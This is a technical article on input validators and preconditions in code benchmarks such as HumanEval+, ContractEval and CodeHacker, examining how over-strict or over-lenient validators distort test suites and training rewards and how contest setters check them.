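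The three releases corrected the preconditions of 17 different tasks, a tenth of HumanEval. If all 17 were among the 83 tasks that originally had preconditions, they make up a fifth of those. Release 0.3.1 improved more preconditions without listing the tasks. Hand-written preconditions were evidently not reliable, even for functions of a few lines.

The release notes label two of the fixes in release 0.1.6 as medium and five as minor, but they do not show whether any of these fixes loosened an over-strict assertion, tightened an over-lenient one or did both. The same is true of the rest of the 17, so none of them is a documented case of an over-strict precondition, unlike 309C.

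The task descriptions don't settle the direction either. In task 75, the function must decide whether a number is the product of three primes, and the docstring limits the number to less than 100. In *HumanEval/75*, a comment on the dataset's page, augustfr1 points out that many of the original tests use larger numbers. A precondition that follows the docstring would reject those tests. A program that looks up its answer in a list of all such products below 100 satisfies the docstring but fails the original tests. Under WEDGE's rule that a validator must accept every official test, the validator would have to ignore the docstring's limit.

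The docstring for task 116 is contradictory. It asks for a function that sorts non-negative whole numbers by how many ones they have in binary, but one of its examples sorts the numbers from −2 to −6. A precondition that required non-negative numbers would reject that example. Accepting it doesn't help much, because the printed result is −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, while HumanEval's original reference returns −4, −2, −6, −5, −3. The example is therefore doubtful evidence of which inputs are valid, although sample inputs are usually the safest evidence.

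Two other entries in the table are relevant to lost edge inputs. Tasks 0, 3, 9 and 148 received new preconditions in release 0.1.6, but their test cases changed only in release 0.2.0. The preconditions may have been tightened, which requires removing old tests, or loosened, which requires adding new ones. Either way, the tests needed a separate correction, as they do for 309C.

In release 0.1.7, EvalPlus removed extreme inputs from task 32, which asks for a function that finds a zero of a polynomial. The docstring sets no limit on the size of the coefficients. Very large values can overflow ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may be why the maintainers removed them, but the release note gives no reason. If the removed inputs were valid, a program that fails on large coefficients can now pass. The maintainers added a precondition to the task in release 0.2.0 and corrected its expected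 outputs in 0.2.1.

### ContractEval: tests made from the assertions

ContractEval, a benchmark by Lim and colleagues, measures whether a program rejects invalid inputs. It defines "invalid" by the assertions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar extension of the MBPP tasks.

The language model o4-mini translates each assertion into a logical constraint. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then looks for inputs that violate some of the assertions and meet the others. A task with n assertions has 2^n − 1 combinations to violate, so task 113, with three assertions, has seven. No input can produce some of these combinations, since an item that isn't a string can't pass the `isdigit` test.

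Next, ContractEval runs each input on the reference solution twice, once without the assertions and once with them. The input becomes a test if the first run finishes normally and the second stops at the intended assertion. A program passes the test by rejecting the input.

This procedure does not distinguish an over-strict assertion from a sound one. The input `[""]` for task 113 meets both conditions, because the reference handles it without the assertions and stops at the third assertion with them. It could become a test that a program passes only by rejecting an empty string. The solver might not produce this input, because o4-mini may translate `isdigit` into a constraint that accepts empty strings. In HumanEval+, the assertion prevents a program from being penalised for crashing on the empty string, but in ContractEval it would penalise a program for counting zero odd digits. If a developer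 used such tests for reward, training would encourage models to reject inputs that the task may permit.

The double run also misses the circular case described above. If the solver proposed an empty list for `average`, the defective reference would crash even without the assertion, so ContractEval would discard the input. The double run can only detect assertions that are stricter than the reference needs.

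To check whether the assertions matched the tasks, Lim and colleagues had o4-mini compare them with the descriptions of 542 tasks. It judged 88.04% to be aligned, and they dropped the other 65 or so tasks. Misaligned assertions could be irrelevant, too restrictive or contradictory, but the paper doesn't give a separate count for each.

The 88% is also hard to interpret because 542 is the total number of tasks in HumanEval+ and the current MBPP+, but HumanEval+ originally had preconditions for only about half of its tasks. The judge is a language model and may overlook details such as how `isdigit` behaves on an empty string.

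ContractEval can still help find over-strict assertions. Its tests are inputs that an assertion rejects but the reference solution handles, and these are the rejections most worth checking against the docstrings. The solver has already reduced them to a few per assertion.

### When the docstring is silent

The assertion in `average` was wrong because the docstring specified the result for an empty list. If the docstring said only "Return the mean of the numbers", that result would be unspecified, and one program might return 0, another might return None, and a third might raise an error.

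The worst option is to keep the input and treat the reference's output as the only correct one. Suppose the reference returns 0 for an empty list, and a model writes eight programs that agree on all other inputs. Five also return 0 and three deliberately raise an error. Training then discourages the three, although raising an error is reasonable and the model had no way to know the convention. Liu and colleagues similarly complain that vague descriptions in benchmarks make capable models look incapable.

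Excluding the input avoids this because all eight programs then earn the same reward, so leaving the behavior unspecified does no harm within this group. But exclusion also lets through programs that are clearly wrong, such as one that loops forever on an empty list. Exclusion suits an input with no sensible result, such as an empty list passed to a function that returns the largest element. It suits `[""]` in task 113 less well, because the obvious count is zero.

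A developer can instead clarify the edge case in the problem statement. Adding "return 0 for an empty list" makes the input valid and gives it one correct answer. The developer could instead say that the list is never empty, which makes the assertion correct by definition. Liu and colleagues suggest this second option when they propose putting preconditions in the prompt alongside the description. Either change means revising each statement, and a model that does the revising can introduce its own misreadings. Naming the edge case also gives the model in training less practice at noticing it on its own.

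Longer task descriptions may also lead models to solve fewer tasks. In ContractEval, o4-mini rewrote the descriptions to state the input constraints, and the share of tasks that five open-weight models solved fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from the extra checks the models then tried to write. Even so, in the version Lim and colleagues published in 2026, the models' code rejected only 23% to 41% of the invalid inputs when the description stated the constraints, and none when it did not.

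The remaining option is to accept any reasonable behaviour. For `average`, a checker could accept 0, None or a ValueError, the error that Python programmers commonly raise for an unsuitable argument. It would still fail a program that returned 17 or never finished, so it tests more than excluding the input does. The list of accepted behaviours is hard to draw up, because a checker that accepts only ValueError fails programs that signal the problem in another sensible way, but one that accepts every kind of error gives an accidental division by zero the same reward as a deliberate refusal.

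Settling the docstring's meaning is the best choice where one answer is clearly natural, because the doubtful input can then be used as an ordinary test. A checker is fairer where several behaviours are equally sensible and easy to list. Excluding the input takes less work than either and may be the only practical choice for thousands of tasks, but developers who do this should label the input "unspecified" instead of "invalid", so that they can find and restore it if someone later clarifies the docstring.

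## CodeHacker: attacking validators with valid edge inputs

Sample inputs, official tests and AutoCode's 40 labelled inputs are all created before anyone has seen the validator they will test, so a validator can pass them all and still have one wrong limit. CodeHacker, which Shi and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, has a language model read the validator's code and look for an input that the validator classifies wrongly. They cite the 309C validator, which wrongly excluded zero, as an example of the errors that can be repaired using such inputs.

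CodeHacker takes its name from Codeforces, where contestants earn points by "hacking" each other's programs with valid inputs that make the programs fail. CodeHacker automates this to produce better tests. A hack counts only if the input is valid, so the system needs a good validator before it can attack programs.

### The attack loop

The algorithm for validators has four steps:

1. A model writes a validator from the task's constraints.
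2. The model receives the constraints and the validator's code. It proposes one input that it believes to be valid and one that it believes to be invalid.
3. The validator runs on both. If it rejects the first or accepts the second, the attack has succeeded. Both inputs go into the prompt, the model writes a new validator, and the count of failed attacks returns to zero.
4. If the validator classifies both inputs as the model expected, the count rises by one. The loop returns to step 2 and ends after K failed attacks in a row.

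In the gap task, a list may have between 1 and 200,000 numbers. If the validator's code requires at least 2, the model can detect the mismatch and propose a list with one number. The validator rejects this list, and the prompt used to generate the next validator includes it as a valid input.

The invalid inputs are for finding validators that are too lenient. One example is the validator for Codeforces 177C2, a task about a social network of up to 2,000 people with at most 100,000 pairs of friends. That validator allowed every possible pair, almost two million, so a correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time.

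The loop counts any result other than acceptance as an error on the valid input, so it would also detect a validator that crashes or times out on a very large list. But the model has to supply that list, and Wang and colleagues point out that a language model cannot write out a graph with a million points. CodeHacker's prompt for attacking checkers asks for each input as text. If the validator prompt does the same, the model probably couldn't write out a list of 200,000 numbers. When CodeHacker attacks a contestant's program, it avoids this problem by having the model write a C++ program that prints the input, and the same method would work for validators.

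After a rewrite, the loop tests the new validator only on new inputs. The model's prompt includes the earlier failures, but the algorithm never checks that the new code handles them, so fixing one limit could bring back an older fault. A developer could prevent this with little extra work by saving every input and running each new validator on all of them.

### Reading the code or using a fixed set

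Small inputs could not expose the validator for "Perpendicular Segments" that used 1.4 instead of √2. A model that reads the code can find the 1.4 and work out which inputs fall between the two limits. The fixed set that Zhou and colleagues use would include such an input only by luck.

A fixed set gives every candidate the same inputs, so their scores are comparable, and a developer can rerun it after any change. Its inputs are also independent of the validator's code, whereas a model that reads the code may accept its limits instead of checking them against the problem statement. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that adding the validator to the prompt makes a model more likely to write inputs and generators that count as valid, which suggests that the code influences what the model writes. That influence helps when the validator is right, but an attacker has to resist it.

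CodeHacker's prompt tells the model to list every constraint in the statement and then check whether the code enforces it. This works well for missing constraints and for wrong limits, because the limit is in both the statement and the code. It is less suited to rules that the validator enforces but the statement doesn't contain. If a validator for the gap task requires two different values in the list, the model will find that the code enforces every constraint in the statement. The extra rule stands out only if the model also looks for the sentence in the statement that justifies each check in the code. The prompt does ask for legal inputs that the validator is likely to reject, so the model may still find the rule, but adding this second check to the prompt would make that more likely.

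### When the model mislabels an input

The loop treats the model's labels as correct. *HARDTESTGEN* has a model write a validation program to avoid asking it directly whether each input is valid. CodeHacker also judges its tests with a program, but relies on the model's direct judgement to decide whether that program is correct.

A wrong label can lead the model to make a correct validator too strict or too loose. Suppose the model miscounts while writing an input for the gap task, so the input starts with n = 40 but lists only 39 numbers. The model labels the input valid, and a correct validator rejects it. The loop treats the rejection as a sign that the validator is too strict, and the model may then write one that accepts a list of any length. Malformed lists can then enter the test suite, and correct programs that try to read the missing number will fail.

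The opposite mistake makes the validator too strict. A model might label the list 5 5 5 invalid on the false assumption that a gap requires two different values. When a correct validator accepts the list, the attack appears to succeed, and the next version may reject all lists of equal numbers, which is the kind of fault the loop is supposed to remove.

If a validator is already correct, every successful attack on it depends on a wrong label. The prompt makes such mistakes more likely because its instruction to identify logical flaws implies that there are some. A larger K helps find more real faults, but it also gives the model more chances to mislabel an input. For illustration, the table uses two invented rates: an attack on an over-strict validator succeeds 30% of the time, and 2% of attacks on a correct validator include a wrong label.

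| K | Chance that an over-strict validator survives | Chance that a correct validator is rewritten at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 6% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 33% |

A later round may undo the damage, but the mislabelled input stays in the prompt and continues to mislead the model. The table also assumes that attacks are independent, which is optimistic because a misreading is likely to recur, as with AutoCode's labels. If it does, the model will fail to catch a validator with the same mistake, however large K is, and will keep attacking a validator that has the right value.

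There is some evidence that models often produce invalid inputs when they need valid ones. With GPT-5-Mini, CodeHacker broke 51.4% of the programs it attacked, but only 46.6% when the model couldn't revise its inputs after feedback. Shi and colleagues say this feedback is essential for correcting invalid inputs. The validator can catch these mistakes when CodeHacker attacks programs, but nothing in the algorithm catches them when it attacks the validator itself.

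### Human review and a missing cross-check

Shi and colleagues therefore had people review the validators that the loop modified, and experts repaired fewer than 5% of cases. Reviewing a modification is fairly easy. In the 309C validator, for example, the permitted range of one variable changed, so the reviewer only has to look up that variable in the problem statement.

But a review of modified validators doesn't cover the unchanged ones, so no reviewer sees a validator if a repeated misreading makes all K attacks on it fail. A developer could also review a random sample of the unchanged validators to estimate how often this happens.

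Checkers have an additional, automated safeguard that the validator algorithm lacks. When an attack on a checker appears to succeed, a trusted source supplies the correct output for that input, and this output goes into the prompt for the next version.

The most direct equivalent would be to submit the disputed input to the original contest judge, as Chen and colleagues did for CodeSpecBench. But Shi and colleagues say it is impermissible to evaluate AI agents by submitting generated tests to public judges, because automated submissions slow the service for human contestants. They run their own attacks offline. A developer could also work offline by running several accepted solutions on each disputed input and, if the solutions disagree or crash, having a person check the input before any rewrite. This would probably catch the list with a missing number, though not every invalid input.

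### What the pass rates measure

For their main evaluation, Shi and colleagues drew 2,000 tasks from CodeContests+. Half have a single correct output, and the other half need a checker. They ran the refined validators on the tests that five datasets provide for these tasks, removed those the validators rejected, and measured how well the remaining tests judged human-written C++ programs. CodeContests++ is their version of CodeContests+ with added inputs from successful attacks on programs.

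| Dataset | Tests accepted by the refined validators | True positive and true negative rate, single right output | True positive and true negative rate, checker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.41% | 98.96%, 76.33% | 84.73%, 77.69% |
| TACO | 81.84% | 96.46%, 83.70% | 82.67%, 85.48% |
| HardTests | 97.32% | 98.33%, 79.25% | 86.56%, 75.37% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.66% | 96.02%, 85.72% | 96.62%, 84.04% |
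| CodeContests++ | 100.00% | 95.86%, 96.31% | 96.38%, 96.05% |

The 99.66% for CodeContests+ only reflects how often its old validators accepted invalid inputs. Every test in the dataset had already passed an old validator, so if the new validators are right, the remaining 0.34% are tests that the old ones wrongly accepted. Valid inputs that the old validators rejected never entered the dataset, so they can't affect the percentage. It would be 100% for the 309C fault, so a high figure doesn't show that a validator is nearly perfect.

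The tests in the original CodeContests are more informative because they predate both sets of validators. The refined validators accepted 71.41% of them, while Wang and colleagues reported 67.1% for the old validators. With about 101 tests per task, that difference of 4.3 percentage points would be some 8,700 inputs across 2,000 tasks. Looser validators could explain the difference, but it may have nothing to do with strictness, because the two studies used different sets of tasks. Half of the 2,000 tasks need a checker, compared with about a quarter on Codeforces as a whole.

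Running the old and new validators on the same set of old tests would settle this. Each test that the old validator rejects and the new one accepts is either a valid input that the repair recovered or an invalid input that the new validator lets in. A person could sort a sample of these tests by reading the problem statements. The comparison would require no model training or new inputs.

### Why the refined validators lowered the true negative rate

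On the 1,000 tasks that need a checker, Shi and colleagues also added their improvements one at a time.

| Configuration | True negative rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ as released | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With refined validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With refined checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With inputs from successful attacks as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

Better validators made the suites slightly worse at failing incorrect programs. Shi and colleagues attribute this to masking. Some incorrect programs had failed only on invalid inputs, which counted as a correct verdict although the test was unfair, and these programs passed once the refined validators removed those inputs. Some correct programs had also failed on invalid inputs, which would explain why the true positive rate rose by 0.16 points.

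This explanation is plausible, but neither rate could have moved the other way, because the refined validators only removed tests from the existing suites. A program that passes every test in a suite still passes after some are removed, so filtering can never lower the true positive rate or raise the true negative rate. The experiment shows that the old suites contained some invalid tests and that removing them had a small effect.

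This step of the experiment cannot measure over-strictness, because filtering an existing suite with a looser validator cannot restore inputs that the suite never contained. The rates could have been the same even if all 1,000 old validators had rejected every one-element list.

Any benefit from loosening the validators would appear in the last row. The refined validators decide which attack inputs are valid, so for 309C they would accept a new input containing a zero, which the old validator would have rejected. The true negative rate rises by 12 points in this row, but the table does not show how many of those points depend on inputs that only the refined validators accept.

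Faulty validators may account for few of the bugs that the old test suites missed. Shi and colleagues describe an attack on a program for Codeforces 1388A, where the task is to write a number N as the sum of four different positive numbers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. The program always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30, which repeats a number when N is 36, 40 or 44. None of these values is at a limit of the task, so a validator with a wrong limit would still have accepted them. Another program fails at n = 998,787 in a task where n can be as large as a million. The old suites missed these bugs because no one had looked for the right input, and no validator needed repair.

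The 12-point gain may also overstate how much the suites improved. CodeHacker writes its inputs to break particular programs. If those programs are also used to calculate the true negative rate, part of the gain is guaranteed. A fairer test would attack one group of incorrect programs and measure the rate on another.

The true positive rate fell by 0.24 points in the last step. Shi and colleagues regard such falls as corrections, because the new inputs expose bugs in programs that the original judge had accepted. But the rate would also fall if the loop had wrongly loosened a validator, because correct programs can fail on the invalid inputs it would then admit. Most of the disputed inputs that Liang and colleagues examined were invalid. That share should be much lower among inputs that pass CodeHacker's validators, but someone would have to read the inputs to confirm this.

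A researcher could measure how much of the gain in true negative rate depended on looser validators without running new attacks. The researcher would run the old CodeContests+ validators on all the added inputs, check by hand that the rejected inputs are valid, and measure the true negative rate with and without them. The difference between the two rates would be the part of the gain that depended on looser validators.

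### The training comparison

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using all-or-nothing rewards and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They trained it once with CodeContests+ and once with CodeContests++, then tested each resulting model on 287 LiveCodeBench problems. The training tasks came from Codeforces and the test problems from AtCoder, another contest platform, so the two sets should not overlap.

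Each cell gives the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt and within five attempts. The overall figures are based on 67 easy, 68 medium and 152 hard problems, the counts that fit the published percentages.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.04, 97.01 | 63.24, 73.53 | 11.84, 25.00 | 42.5, 53.3 |
| CodeContests+ | 94.03, 97.01 | 58.82, 75.00 | 15.13, 26.97 | 43.9, 54.7 |
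| CodeContests++ | 94.03, 98.51 | 66.18, 80.88 | 17.11, 27.63 | 46.7, 56.8 |

The model trained with CodeContests++ did at least as well as the one trained with CodeContests+ in every cell. Overall, it solved eight more problems at the first attempt and six more within five attempts. These gains are small, and differences of this size can easily arise by chance. On medium problems, for example, the model trained with CodeContests+ solved three fewer at the first attempt than the untrained model.

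CodeContests++ has refined checkers and new attack inputs as well as repaired validators, so even a much larger gain would not show that repairing validators helps. Most of the improvement in the true negative rate came with the attack inputs. The model may have gained from tests like N = 36 in 1388A, which the old validators would also have accepted.

Zhang and colleagues varied the validator separately, but they only compared having one with having none. Removing a validator brings back both the invalid inputs and any valid ones it had wrongly rejected, so the loss of 1.82 LiveCodeBench points with all-or-nothing rewards combines two effects. With partial credit, which makes invalid tests less harmful, the loss was only 1.18 points. This is consistent with invalid inputs causing most of the loss, but the benefit of the recovered edge inputs could be anything from zero upwards.

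### An experiment that would isolate the repair

To measure the effect of over-strict validators on training, a researcher could start with tasks where the repaired validator accepts valid inputs that the old one rejected, and confirm those inputs by hand. All training runs would use the same tasks, checkers and starting model, with known invalid tests removed, and would differ only in their test suites:

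| Test suite | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Old tests only | Shows the result with the edge inputs missing |
| Old tests and the recovered edge inputs | Shows the result after the repair |
| Old tests and an equal number of other valid inputs | Shows what extra tests achieve by themselves |

The effect of the repair is the difference between the second and third suites. Comparing only the first two would confuse the repair's effect with the benefit of having more tests. Each suite would need several training runs, because chance could move a score by a few problems. The final evaluation should report failures on edge inputs separately, since solving one more of the 287 problems raises the overall score by only 0.35 points.

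The run with old tests should come first. If almost none of its fully rewarded programs fail on the recovered edge inputs, the model rarely makes these mistakes on these tasks, and the other runs are unlikely to show a difference. If many fail, the other runs can show whether rewarding those programs made the trained model worse.

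## How contest setters test validators, with a worked check

A developer can find an over-strict validator without a training run by running it on inputs known to be valid and looking for rejections. Contest setters have built tools for this kind of check because one bad test can spoil a contest. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem, and its tutorial on writing them warns that even the setters of the 2007 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) made mistakes.

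### Inputs with a known verdict

Setters exchange tasks as packages that hold the statement, tests, validators and example solutions. Kattis, a contest platform, describes a package format with an optional folder for inputs that the validators must reject. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists support for such inputs among the changes in version 2025-09.

A draft of the format's documentation shows why this folder is not enough. Its example task is to read a whole number *a* between −32,768 and 32,766 and print *a* + 1. The folder contains three invalid inputs: the number 32767, the word "zero" and the pair "0 0". The draft's Python validator rejects all three, so it passes the folder's test, but it also rejects every valid input. Its last check refers to `sys.readline`, which does not exist in Python, so the script crashes there, and the format treats any exit code other than 42 as a rejection.

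The format also requires every validator to accept all the sample and judging inputs, so running the script once on the sample input, 1, would expose the crash. If the author then corrected the line to `sys.stdin.readline()`, the sample would pass, but the script would still reject 32,766 because it requires `int(line) < 32766`. Only an input of 32,766 would expose this second fault.

A package can contain several validators, and an input must pass all of them. Adding another validator therefore can't restore valid inputs that an over-strict one rejects, and may reject more of them.

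Polygon, the system in which setters prepare Codeforces problems, lets them save validator tests, each with an expected verdict of valid or invalid, and rerun the whole set after any change. Fefer_Ivan, who announced the feature, wrote that setters often neglected to test validators, or tested them by hand and kept no record, so a co-author could not repeat the tests after a correction. Polygon now warns setters whose validators have no tests. Codeforces' *Polygon API Documentation* describes a command for adding these tests from a program, so a pipeline could upload its edge inputs automatically.

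*Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) tells ICPC judges to write a validator for every problem and to include boundary cases in the tests, but its own example contains an over-strict validator rule. The example is a game in which a point must travel between a floor and a ceiling made of straight segments. The problem statement lists the corners of each from left to right with "non-decreasing" x values, so two corners can share an x value and form a vertical wall. The advice on the validator, however, calls for "increasing x values", which would reject such a wall if enforced strictly.

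This is probably loose wording, but a validator that followed it strictly would reject three of the four sample inputs. It would also hide the bug in a program that computes each segment's slope by dividing by the difference in x, which crashes on a vertical wall. Running the validator on the samples would expose this error before it did any harm. The same advice is also too lenient, in a way the samples would not reveal, because it leaves out several of the statement's guarantees, such as the rule that a curve must not cross itself.

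### Limits read from the validator

Testlib can also record whether the tests reach the limits. A validator written with it usually reads a number with a call such as `inf.readInt(1, 10000, "t")`, which gives the minimum, the maximum and a name. The validator can log which variables reached their minimum or maximum, and Polygon warns the author about any limit that no test reached (fcspartakm, 2015, *Testlib and Polygon Updates (June, 2015)*). These warnings help find gaps in a generator. For example, they would have shown that no garden in the CodeContests+ commands for the garden task had the permitted 100 columns.

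But testlib compares each value with the limits in the call, not with those in the statement. The 309C validator's call permitted exponents from 1 to 60, although the statement allows 0. With that call, testlib records the minimum as reached as soon as one exponent is 1. It doesn't log inputs with a zero, because it writes the log only after the validator has accepted an input. The suite therefore appears to cover the lower limit.

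In 309C the log might still have helped by accident. The validator's later check rejected every exponent above 29, so no accepted test could reach the call's upper bound of 60, and the log would have lacked a maximum for that variable. A setter who investigated the warning would have looked at the line with the wrong minimum. If the call's range had been 1 to 29, there would have been no warning.

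MikeMirzayanov, who leads Codeforces, added another check to Polygon after a mismatch between a statement and a validator affected a contest. Polygon now extracts limits from the statement's source text, compares them with those in the validator and warns the author if they differ. He notes that this works only for simple constant limits. It would probably not help with 1 ≤ 2^(b_j) ≤ 1,000,000,000, where the limit on b_j has to be calculated. The warnings can also be wrong. When Oogway_ asked about several that seemed unfounded, one reply attributed them to complicated formulas in the statement, and another suggested that the minimums in the statement and validator really did differ.

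A commenter on MikeMirzayanov's post proposed defining each limit once and inserting it into the statement, the validator and the generator. This would prevent copying errors when a setter chooses the limits. But a model that builds tests for an existing task has to read the limits from the statement, and if it misreads one, a shared constant puts the mistake in every program that uses it.

The log also omits variables with digits in their names, and an author can switch off a warning by putting a tilde beside the variable's name. Nor does the log cover conditions that the validator checks in separate code, such as a limit on the total length of several lists. For these, testlib lets the author declare named cases, called "features", at the start of the validator and mark each one when an input contains it. Polygon warns if no test contains a declared feature. fcspartakm gives disconnected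 graphs and large trees as examples.

Features can also catch an over-strict limit if the author takes their values from the problem statement. Suppose the statement allows a total length of 200,000, but the validator mistakenly requires less. The validator will reject every input with that total, so a feature for "total is exactly 200,000" will never appear in the log, and the author will get a warning. The person or model that writes the feature should not copy the number from the validator.

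The simplest check needs no special library. A developer computes the smallest and largest value of each variable in the finished suite and compares them with the limits in the problem statement. In a suite filtered by the 309C validator, the smallest exponent would be 1, but the statement allows 0. The developer then gives the validator an input with an exponent of 0 to find out whether the validator or the generator caused the gap.

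### A check on four faulty validators

The following check uses a made-up extension of the gap task. The first line of input gives t, the number of arrays, between 1 and 10,000. For each array, the input then gives its length n, between 1 and 200,000, followed by n whole numbers between 0 and 1,000,000,000. The array lengths add up to at most 200,000. For each array, the program must print the largest gap between neighbours after sorting, or 0 if n is 1.

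The edge inputs come only from these sentences. The smallest and largest values are easy to include, but the limits on t and on the total length need more thought, because 10,000 arrays of 200,000 numbers each would exceed the total. An input with 10,000 arrays of 20 numbers each reaches both limits at once.

```
V = 1_000_000_000                  # limits copied from the statement
T, TOTAL = 10_000, 200_000

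edge_inputs = {
    "one element":         [[7]],
    "a zero":              [[0, 5]],
    "equal values":        [[7, 7]],
    "largest value":       [[3, V]],
    "longest array":       [list(range(1, TOTAL + 1))],
    "most arrays":         [[1, 2]] * T,
    "most arrays, full":   [list(range(1, TOTAL // T + 1))] * T,
    "everything smallest": [[0]],
    "all zeros, longest":  [[0] * TOTAL],
}

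def as_text(arrays):
    lines = [str(len(arrays))]
    for a in arrays:
        lines += [str(len(a)), " ".join(map(str, a))]
    return "\n".join(lines) + "\n"
```

Now suppose four validators each have one planted fault and are otherwise correct. The first requires n to be at least 2, the second requires the total length to be below 200,000, the third requires values to be at least 1, and the fourth requires the values within each array to be distinct. A correct validator accepts all nine inputs.

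| Edge input | Requires n ≥ 2 | Requires total < 200,000 | Requires values ≥ 1 | Requires distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One element | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| A zero | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Equal values | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Largest value | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Longest array | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
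| Most arrays (n = 2) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Most arrays, full (n = 20) | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Everything smallest | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| All zeros, longest | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Requiring n ≥ 2 and distinct values keeps the tests from exposing the crashes described earlier for the gap task. If the total must be below 200,000, a program passes even if it stores all the numbers in a shared buffer that holds only 199,999. If zeros are excluded, a program can pass even if it treats 0 as an empty slot and ignores it, which gives a gap of 0 instead of 5 for the array 0 5.

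Inputs that vary one thing at a time are the easiest to interpret. "Everything smallest" breaks two of the planted rules, so a validator with both faults would stop at one, and the other would stay hidden until the next run. Inputs that combine limits are still useful because some faults appear only in combination. The two rows without a rejection can catch faults not planted here, such as a validator that requires t to be below 10,000. If "most arrays, full" fails but "most arrays" passes, the limit on t is probably correct and the fault is probably in the check on the total.

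The set also needs invalid inputs just outside the limits, to catch a repair that loosens the validator too much: t = 0, t = 10,001, n = 0, a total of 200,001, a value of −1 and a value of 1,000,000,001. All four faulty validators reject all six, so these inputs would not have revealed any of the planted faults.

### The largest inputs under the real time limit

A validator with the correct input limits can still time out on the largest inputs, so the developer should run it on maximal inputs under the same time limit, memory limit and machine load as in production. One array of 200,000 numbers just below a billion gives a nearly maximal file, and 10,000 arrays of 20 numbers test the work that the validator repeats for each array. Verhoeff and colleagues describe a similar routine in which the technical team times solutions in the contest environment before setting a time limit.

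Validators can time out too. Imdie (2024), in *About "Denial of Judgement" verdicts on CodeForces*, reported that test 52 of problem 1765L produced a message that the validator had returned an unexpected time-limit verdict. Code that had passed earlier got the same result. The user saw the error and complained, but a training pipeline could silently drop such a test, so it should record timeouts and crashes separately from rejections. Eolymp, another judging site, has a separate verdict, "Broken", for inputs that could not be produced at all, which points to a problem with the generator rather than the validator.

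### Where valid inputs come from, and who decides

The check depends on evidence that its inputs are valid. Anyone can confirm that the nine inputs above are valid by comparing a few numbers with the problem statement. Sample inputs and official tests, where they exist, are also good sources of valid inputs. So are successful hacks on Codeforces, because the platform validates every hack before running it on a contestant's program.

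Inputs that the validator under test has already accepted can't reveal valid cases it wrongly rejects. Model-labeled inputs, as in AutoCode's selection and CodeHacker's attacks, can suggest where to look, but someone has to confirm each label before using it to change a validator. It also helps if the person who lists the edge inputs has not seen the validator. Verhoeff and colleagues ask problem authors to withhold their summary of the tricky points from the other judges at first, so that the judges' solutions stay independent.

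When a validator rejects a supposedly valid input, the developer should look for a sentence in the problem statement that forbids it. If there is none, the input is valid, however unusual it looks. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) promise contestants that the statement will specify the format and bounds of all input data and that the tests will follow them.

If the wording is ambiguous, the samples and official tests often resolve it, as they do for the vertical walls in the ICPC example. During a contest, a team can also ask the judges for a clarification, and a developer working with an old task may find the answer in the contest's announcements. If the wording is still ambiguous, the developer can treat the input like one that a docstring doesn't cover.

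### What a clean run of random inputs proves

Suppose a validator wrongly rejects a share p of the valid inputs from some random generator. It accepts k independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If the validator accepts 10 random valid inputs, the limit is 26%, so even a validator that rejects a quarter of all valid inputs could plausibly have passed. With 30 inputs the limit is 9.5%, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

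The limit applies only to inputs from the same generator, weighted by how often it produces them. If the generator in the constructed task produced one array with a random length from 1 to 200,000 and random values from the full range, the four planted faults would have very different chances of being noticed.

| Fault | Chance that one random input exposes it | Chance that at least one of 30 does |
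|---|---|---|
| Requires n ≥ 2 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.015% |
| Requires total < 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.015% |
| Requires values ≥ 1 | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Requires distinct values | about 80% | almost 100% |

Long random arrays nearly always contain a repeated value, so the last fault shows up immediately. A validator with the other three faults would almost certainly accept all 30 inputs. A tester would then correctly conclude that it rejects fewer than 9.5% of such inputs, but the validator would still cause every test to miss three kinds of bug.

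The formula gives no such limit for hand-picked inputs, because it assumes each input is drawn at random and has chance p of hitting the fault. One array with n = 1 always exposes the first fault, whereas a thousand hand-written arrays of medium length never do. If a validator accepts ten edge inputs, it has none of the faults those inputs would expose, but this does not show that it accepts at least 74% of valid inputs. A developer needs edge inputs to catch foreseeable faults and random inputs to catch unforeseen faults that affect many inputs.

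### Grammars that are too narrow

Some systems have no separate validator that could reject an edge input. *LogiCase* (Sung, Aditi and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) uses a model to translate the input section of a problem statement into a grammar, a set of rules for building an input piece by piece. Ordinary grammars can't ensure that an array's length matches the number given on its first line, so *LogiCase* adds counters. For the constructed task, the grammar would read t, set a counter to t and apply the rule for one array until the counter reached zero. The grammar comes with a list of limits on the variables.

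The same grammar can generate inputs and check them. If its minimum value is 1 but the problem statement allows 0, it never generates a zero and rejects any zero from another source. Every generated input satisfies the grammar, so these inputs produce no rejections to log.

Sung and colleagues measured this. They wrote grammars by hand for 1,500 problems from CodeContests, used 1,200 to train CodeT5, a small code model, and evaluated several models on 271 of the rest. A machine-written grammar counts as *valid* if the hand-written one accepts all the tests it generates, and as *general* if it accepts all the sampled tests from the hand-written one. A grammar that is valid but not general produces only good tests and misses some that the statement allows. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of problems:

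| Model that wrote the grammars | Valid grammars | Valid but not general | General but not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained CodeT5, 10 candidates | 220 | 8 | 8 |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 211 | 21 | 3 |
| ChatGPT with one example | 180 | 32 | 3 |
| Gemini with five examples | 121 | 10 | 2 |

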